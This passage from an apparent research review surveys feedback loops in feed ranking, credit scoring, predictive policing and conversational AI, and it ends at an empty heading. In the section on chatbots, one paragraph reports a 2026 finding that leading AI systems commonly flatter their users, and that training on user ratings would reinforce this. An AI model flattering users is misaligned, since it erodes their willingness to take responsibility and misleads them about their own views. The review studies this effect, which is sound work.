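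The independent experts Science Media Centre Spain consulted considered the study rigorous. Belén Laspra, of the University of Oviedo, thought its most significant contribution was showing that the effect persisted, and stressed that opinions on particular issues had changed while political identities had not. She added that journalists and politicians have a strong presence on X, so small shifts there may reach people who never use it. Ramón Salaverría, of the University of Navarra, said that a seven-week study could not show the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results might be different today.

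The study covers active users in one country during one summer, and participants reported their own opinions in a survey. About 85 per cent said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. Some of the others must have used the other feed, which would make the measured effects slightly too small. Self-reporting is a bigger problem for the political answers, because people who knew they were in a study of X's feed may have guessed its purpose. But guessing would not easily explain why one switch had an effect and the other didn't.

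### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before this study, the largest experiments had suggested that feed algorithms have little influence on politics. Academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. According to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA), the terms let Meta reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and barred it from censoring the findings.

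*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved people from the ranked feed to a chronological one. It ran between October and December with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil or hateful content. Their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Polarization again stayed the same, but people knew less about the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

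Both experiments took away a feature that people had used for years, so they resemble only the half of the X study that switched the algorithm off, which also found no effect. The Meta results are therefore equally compatible with a lasting effect that had built up before 2020 and with no effect at all. Nobody tested what happens when Facebook users see a ranked feed for the first time.

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed that were meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, so the chronological group was compared with a ranked feed that probably showed less of this news than usual.

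The accounts people keep following cannot account for every null result. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe a three-month experiment with 23,377 participants. They reduced how often users saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, including those the users had chosen to follow. Such sources made up 36 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed noticeably. If followed accounts kept opinions in place, showing fewer of their posts should have had some effect.

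One likely reason is that Facebook is much less political than X. For the median Facebook user, about 7 per cent of posts were about politics, compared with nearly half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. Most of the posts that Nyhan and colleagues pushed down must have been family news and hobbies.

The results are also closer than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect on X was 0.12. The two studies also differed in what they measured. Both measured affective polarization, and neither found a change in it. The opinions that changed on X concerned events of that summer, and people may hold such opinions less firmly than their feelings about a political party.

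### Moving hostile posts up or down

A study on X the following year did shift affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept the ranked feed and moved only certain posts within it. In the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), Martin Saveski, one of the lead researchers, contrasted this with earlier studies, which had demoted users with similar views or replaced the whole feed.

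The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. When a participant opened X, the extension sent their feed to a server, where a large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

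An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design. After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, who saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds it did not re-rank.

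Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. The effect was similar for both parties. The P values were 0.035 and 0.036, so neither result is strong alone, but together they are more convincing. If re-ranking had no effect, two separate experiments would both produce results at least this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 tries.

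Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point change to about three years of the rise in affective polarization among the US public. The effect sounds large in this comparison mostly because the national average moves slowly. Nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades after the first week, so the result doesn't show that a month of cleaner feeds would undo a decade of polarization. The researchers measured the effect one day after the experiment ended. Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

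Two differences help explain why this worked when the chronological feed did not. Switching to a chronological feed removes the algorithm's choices but leaves every hostile post by the accounts a person follows. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts regardless of who wrote them, so their intervention was stronger against these posts and did not depend on undoing years of follows. Their participants also had unusually political feeds, since the study excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5 per cent political content.

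The harm to the platform is less clear. In the 2024 version, the changes in time spent, likes and reposts were too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a trade-press account of the published article, reported a slight fall in time and likes among people with cleaner feeds. Even a slight fall could matter to a company that sells advertising, but the experiments were too small to measure one precisely.

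### Do feeds change what people write?

All these experiments changed what some people read. The rest of the loop, in which ranking affects what people write, is much harder to test. William Brady and colleagues tried to test it on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 US users to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking showed people about 37 per cent more posts that were political or expressed moral outrage before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People with the ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

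Eight weeks may be too short for people to learn a new way of writing. Ordinary users also have less reason to learn one than activists or influencers, whose cause or income depends on reaching an audience. And an influencer with a million readers would hardly notice if a few hundred of them switched feeds. An experiment that assigns feeds to individual readers therefore cannot show how writers respond when everyone's feed changes. Music Lab could detect such effects because each of its worlds had its own history.

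Milli and colleagues point out that if people have already learned to write posts that the ranking rewards, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. A study that uses the chronological feed as its baseline would then understate how much ranking has changed what people read.

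## How do people and institutions respond to being scored?

Influencers want an audience, so they learn which posts a feed rewards. Someone who needs a loan or a welfare payment has a stronger reason to learn what a scoring system rewards, and may find it easier to change their data than their circumstances. Institutions can also distort the data they act on without anybody trying to cheat. A police force, for example, discovers more crime in the districts it patrols most.

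### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in 1975, at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Governments had begun trying to steer their economies by setting money supply targets. Goodhart warned that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he regarded this as a throwaway remark.

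Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a statistical pattern may be genuine but still depend on the institutions that existed when statisticians collected the data, as the relationships in Lucas's critique do. For example, if a government limits bank deposits to curb spending, banks and their customers will find other ways to hold and lend money, and deposits will stop being a guide to spending.

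People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail, some of which involve no cheating. For instance, a company that hires the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants is partly selecting for luck.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about public administration in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers the loss of information but not the damage to the process. Exam results may be a fair guide to teaching while nothing depends on them. If a school's budget depends on them, teachers have a reason to drill pupils for the exam, so the results become less informative and the teaching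 gets worse.

Welfare officials who cannot observe incomes often judge poverty by visible signs such as possessions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which a census asked about flat-screen televisions. To look poorer, people under-reported them by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a programme, and the manipulation that followed was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

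### When is a score worth gaming?

Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification, a term from *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015). The paper opens with the example of a school that selects pupils. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home should help to predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

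Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then looks for the easiest change to their features that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth the effort. The institution wants to classify people by their original features, and because it moves first, it can allow for these changes when it writes the rule.

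Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a credit score of at least 600. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.1, and a loan is worth 8. Raising a score by 80 points costs 8, so anyone less than 80 points short will game the score. If the higher score doesn't make them more likely to repay, the lender has accepted people it meant to reject. A lender that knows these costs can raise the cutoff to 680 to keep them out.

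| Original score | Applicant's cost and result, cutoff 600 | Applicant's cost and result, cutoff 680 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0, rejected | 0, rejected |
| 550 | 5, accepted | 0, rejected |
| 610 | 0, accepted | 7, accepted |
| 650 | 0, accepted | 3, accepted |
| 700 | 0, accepted | 0, accepted |

The higher cutoff gives the lender the customers it wanted, but sound borrowers must now spend money to show that they are sound. An applicant with a score of 610 spends 7 to get a loan worth 8. If sound borrowers' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 680, they spend an average of 4 each, which brings neither them nor the lender any benefit beyond the loans themselves.

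The higher cutoff also works only if raising a score costs everyone the same. Suppose each point costs some applicants 0.2 because they have less time or no adviser. It is worthwhile for them to gain only 40 points, so the lender rejects a sound borrower in this group who started at 620. An applicant whose cost is only 0.05 per point can gain almost 160, so the lender accepts someone who started at 530. No single cutoff sorts all three groups correctly.

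Some ways of raising a credit score do make people more likely to repay. Paying off an old debt probably does, much as studying for a test teaches a pupil something. The basic model leaves out such improvements, and a lender that raised its cutoff to offset every score increase would discourage them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can quickly find a nearly optimal rule if the costs of changing features are "separable". Roughly, this means that each set of features has a number attached, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. The loan and the books are both examples. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a more modest aim, finding a rule that no small change would improve,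 also can't be achieved quickly in general unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

These are worst cases. Using spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues also tested a rule designed for separable costs. It classified the spam better than a standard method, even with little gaming and rough estimates of the spammers' costs.

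### A scoring formula tested in Kenya

Companies usually keep their formulas secret and retrain them when they stop working, but outsiders can often work out a formula from its decisions. Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants partly by how they use their phones, and in 2018 about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

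*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an attempt to build a formula that works even when everyone knows it. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

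In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could observe their normal habits. In other weeks the app paid them random amounts for a single activity, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily they could change each habit. Payment affected the number of texts they sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours.

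In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard formula or a "strategy-robust" one, and either kept it secret or disclosed it together with an earnings calculator.

Both formulas multiply each habit by a weight and add up the results. If a habit has weight *β* and resistance to change *c*, the model predicts that a person of ordinary skill will shift it by *β*/*c*. The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Since *c* for texts is 0.035, the predicted effect is about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula, chosen to fit the behaviour it would produce, deducted only 0.107 cents, so the predicted drop is about 3 texts. Calls are harder to change, and the two formulas paid similar amounts for them.

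The errors arise because some people can change their habits more easily than others. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the researchers could subtract the shift. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

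| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula in use, kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula in use, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Without gaming, the robust formula was 8 cents, or about 2 per cent, less accurate. With disclosure, it was 51 cents more accurate (P = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, which could easily be chance.

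Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. The disclosed robust formula's error was only 9.3 per cent higher than the secret standard formula's, though the robust formula did about 11 per cent worse than it did when secret.

Neither formula predicted income well, as phone habits explained only about 3 per cent of its variation. The experiment therefore shows that allowing for gaming helps, but not that phone data make a useful credit score. The researchers' model also greatly overestimated the disclosed standard formula's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13.

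Secrecy worked fairly well over a single week. When participants knew the formula, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39 per cent when they did not. Real borrowers have months to experiment and more money at stake, so they would probably learn faster. A lender would also have to measure the cost of changing each habit, and measure it again when, say, texts became cheaper. Asking people to guess these costs is cheaper, but the guesses of 171 respondents matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30.

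Retraining was a poor substitute in the researchers' simulations. In one, the retrained formula kept alternating between relying heavily on an easily changed habit and almost ignoring it. Each version fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as the lender used it.

### Patrols that create their own records

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the police had generated by computer from arrest and location data. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) use his case to introduce predictive policing, in which software forecasts who will be involved in crime or where it will happen.

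PredPol, one of the best-known systems, forecasts places. Its developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area:

forecast for an area = background rate + sum over past crimes of *θωe*^(−*ωt*)

Here *t* is the time since each crime, *ω* sets how quickly its effect fades, and *θ* is the average number of further crimes it sets off. The police receive a list of the areas with the highest forecasts and send extra patrols there the next day.

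Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of poor and mostly non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

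The algorithm mostly selected areas that were already over-represented in the records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers discover 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sends them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

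Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
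2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The other district adds nothing to the record that day, whatever happens there.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, just as chance decided which songs became hits in the Music Lab experiment. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the split will probably stay close to 60:40, so past over-policing persists but does not grow.

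It does grow if the crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4 per cent of their time in B.

| Share of patrols in B | B's share of newly recorded crime |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so the patrols keep moving towards B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually receives all of them, but the proof does not establish how long this takes. With 50 balls of each colour at the start, B's share would reach 60 per cent only after roughly 7,000 recorded crimes. The shift is quicker if the crime rates differ more, or if the software discards old records.

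Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Oakland's figures for the two districts with the most recorded drug crime. The districts had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimated drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round, it ended up with all of them.

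Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60 per cent of the patrols. This is much closer to the correct share, but the formula assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. When the researchers simulated PredPol itself, its forecasts were still inaccurate, even with many reported crimes in the data.

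### Dropping some of the records

Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering the data the software receives, without changing the software itself. If patrols go to district A 90 per cent of the time and district B 10 per cent, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. Each district's contribution to the data then depends on its crime rate, not on how often the police visit. In simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true proportions, while PredPol with filtered data fluctuated considerably around them.

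With patrols split 90:10 between two districts of equal crime, the filter keeps only 18 per cent of the discovered crimes. It also corrects for where officers go but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in A and so record twice as many offences, the filtered data will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime does not track true crime, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

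A force could also send some patrols to districts chosen at random, which would measure crime without influence from past records, but those patrols would spend much of their time in quiet places.

### The case for the software

PredPol's main defence was that its algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes and no data on race, which the company said eliminated the risk of civil rights violations. This is a weak argument in a segregated city, because location is closely correlated with race. The company's objections to the evidence against it were stronger. The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac's study did not use predictions actually made for a police force, and that there were few independent studies because the companies had not released their raw data.

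PredPol also did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study examined drug crime because health surveys offer a measure of drug use that does not come from the police. She answered the objection that people do not always take drugs at home by saying that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession. She added that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. That is true of the mechanism, but the strength of the feedback must depend on the crime. Victims usually report a stolen car, so patrols influence records of car theft much less than records of drug possession.

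George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues developed the algorithm and tested it in randomised field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, publishing the results in 2015. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed human analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. A 2018 follow-up found no significant difference between the two kinds of patrol in the racial mix of arrests. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. But the analysts worked from the same police records, so both could have been biased in the same way, and the developers had a stake in the result.

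Several police forces have given up such systems. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and their chief cited the cost during the pandemic. Santa Cruz, California, another early user, banned predictive policing two months later, and Chicago had already abandoned its heat list. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned software that uses profiling alone to predict whether a particular person will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts for places.

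### Learning only from the people you accept

Lenders' records have a similar gap, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Researchers call such data selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender that retrains only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the stable model as its range of possible models allows.

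Their proof uses an extreme case in which everyone would repay. Nine applicants in ten belong to one group and the rest to another, and the lender's formula is so simple that it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With complete records, the lender would score both groups equally and accept everybody. But if its first formula slightly favours the smaller group, the lender sees only that group's repayments, which are perfect, and retraining raises the group's score as far as the formula allows. The lender then rejects nine good borrowers in ten, even though nobody has changed their behaviour, and its data don't reveal the mistake.

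In their remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If accepted applicants with a score of 600 repay 80 per cent of the time, and the chance changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score, a rejected applicant with a score of 550 must have a 70 to 90 per cent chance of repaying. The lender chooses the model that predicts best when the unknown chances take the values within these limits that are worst for that model. Because past models have accepted different people, the limits narrow over time.

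In a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits fell to about 8 percentage points. The model performed almost as well as one that had access to every outcome. It also ended up closer to the stable model than any other method did, including retraining on accepted applicants alone.

The weak point is the figure of 0.2, which a lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In the simulation, setting it 50% too high or too low hardly affected the model's accuracy, but real applicants may be less regular than simulated ones. The lender could estimate the figure by accepting a few low-scoring applicants at random, but it would lose money on those who defaulted, and some would be left with debts they could not repay.

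## Do conversational AI systems change how people think, write and share knowledge?

A conversational AI system answers people's questions, advises them and drafts their text, unlike a lender's formula, which is used to assess them, or a feed, which selects what they see. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, point out that such systems also adapt to each user and simulate empathy, so using one feels like dealing with another person.

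The feedback loop is slower than a feed's, because a language model learns mainly from large collections of text and companies train new models only every few months. But more can pass through it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a blog post may publish its sentences or reuse one of its phrases elsewhere, and a later model may train on either. Most research covers one part of this loop at a time.

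### Learning a machine's bias

The clearest experiments on judgement used simpler systems than chatbots. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces, each group shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65 per cent of new groups as sad.

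The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 per cent. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the picture gives no clue, the best strategy is to always choose the more common answer, which is right 53 per cent of the time.

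Next, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. After each judgement, they saw a second answer from another source and could change their own. The researchers varied both the source of the second answer and what they told participants about it. The table shows how often people said "sad" before they saw the second answer, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds.

| Source of the second answer | What participants believed | "Sad" answers, first block to last |
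|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant change |

Both the program's stronger bias and people's trust in AI mattered. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, but only 11 per cent of those with a person.

In another task, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5, while one that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equal influence.

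Glickman and Sharot also tested the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. The rate did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but the face experiment ran the loop only once. They did not retrain the program on the answers of the people it had influenced, or test whether the bias lasted. Half a second is also very little time to form an independent opinion, so people may resist influence better on questions they know well. However, limited evidence suggests that biased systems also influence more important decisions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*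 (2026), an opinion paper, cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly.

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that leading systems commonly flatter their users. Flattery made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and it made them trust and prefer the system more. If a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, that preference will make it flatter more.

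### Better stories that resemble one another

Randomised experiments on writing have repeatedly found that AI help improves individual texts but makes them more alike. In the best-known one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had people write short stories with no help, with one idea from a language model, or with up to five, and 600 evaluators judged the 293 stories. Evaluators rated stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful, according to The Public's Radio's *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some but at a cost*.

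Researchers measure variety by using software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity among stories written without help was 90.0. It was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with five. These increases are small, but other experiments have found larger ones. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies of creativity with 8,214 participants and estimated that working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations.

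A newer experiment shows that the loss of variety depends on what the AI contributes. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room, and to explain each one briefly. Some worked alone, some received five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and some wrote their own metaphor and received only suggested explanations. The figures measure how closely each metaphor resembled the others in its group, so a higher figure means less variety.

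| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors made both groups' work more alike and nearly erased the extra variety in non-native speakers' work. Suggested explanations barely reduced the variety of metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, the work of writers who had received only suggested explanations was also more alike than that of writers without AI. AI polishing therefore preserved people's ideas but made their wording more uniform.

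Writers still have a reason to accept the AI's ideas, because 351 other people, who did not know which writers had used AI, found the metaphors it suggested more fitting and better explained. They also found native speakers' metaphors more novel when the AI had helped, though the weakest ones gained the most. As with drivers who take the shortcut in the Braess network, each writer does better with the AI's ideas, but the group's work becomes less varied.

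### How the loss grows with adoption

These experiments compare groups in which everybody or nobody has AI help. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens in between. Pick two texts at random from a population in which a share *x* of people use the same AI. Both authors worked alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both used the AI with probability *x*², and otherwise one did each. The average difference between two texts is therefore

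diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* between two AI-assisted ones, and *M* between one of each. The table uses invented values, with *H* at 0.6 and *A* at 0.2.

| Share using the AI | Diversity if *M* = 0.6 | Diversity if *M* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
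| 80% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first people to write with AI do little harm to the variety of texts, and they add to it if the AI's texts are unlike anything people write alone. Route diversity in the Italian traffic simulations similarly rose slightly at low adoption, then fell as adoption grew.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each of eight creative tasks in each setting. As adoption rose, quality rose but diversity generally fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's answer. Diversity fell less when the person and the AI each did part of the work, when they exchanged ideas in smaller steps, or when the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas.

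The formula may also explain a result that seems to contradict the others. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared the stories that networks of people, AI agents, or both produced over repeated rounds. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories and then lost variety, while the mixed network gained variety and finished with the most. A mixed network never reaches full adoption, so people and AI agents can each keep supplying ideas that the other group would not have had.

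### Who gains

People who start behind tend to gain the most from AI help. Doshi told The Public's Radio that the least creative writers improved the most. Dong and Yakura cite other research in which AI help narrowed the gap between native and non-native writers of English. In their own experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native writers with AI help chose to work in their first language and let the AI translate. These writers' metaphors tended to be the most varied, although this comparison was exploratory.

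People can also learn from AI feedback and keep what they learn. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players whose own play improved after they analysed their games with AI. But their openings also became more similar, as happens when people write with AI.

Other experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends partly on instructions and rewards. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that AI-assisted stories were modestly more varied when the researchers rewarded originality rather than technical quality. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment so that the ideas came from a varied set of AI personas, and the assisted stories were no more alike than the unassisted ones. With only 97 stories, the study could have missed a small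 effect, but it would probably have detected a loss of variety as large as the one in the original experiment.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. Those words soon became common in scientific abstracts, but researchers could simply have pasted in ChatGPT's sentences. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have started using the words themselves.

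Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select spontaneous conversation. For each word, they built a baseline from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release, then fell to 15 per cent below it. The decline began around the time OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use and the public learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. The use of other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated.

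The comparison words cannot rule out every other cause. A guest may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or an article without ever using a chatbot. But when Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the words typical of ChatGPT showed no comparable rise.

They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. This shows that people pick up words from a chatbot, but a three-minute delay is too short to show whether they keep them for months. Yakura told Scientific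 American that AI isn't special in influencing behaviour, but that the speed and scale of its introduction are different.

A smaller study, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek's *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found a weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. After 2022, 14 of 20 words associated with AI became more common and 6 became less common, while their synonyms showed no overall change. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, an increase that could be due to chance.

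Some of the increase may reflect what the speakers were discussing. "Align" became more common, perhaps because the hosts talked more about aligning AI with human goals. The mix of speakers changed too. The researchers matched the number of episodes, but Lex Fridman's episodes became so much longer that his podcast's share of the words rose from about a fifth to nearly a third. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

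### Questions that people no longer post

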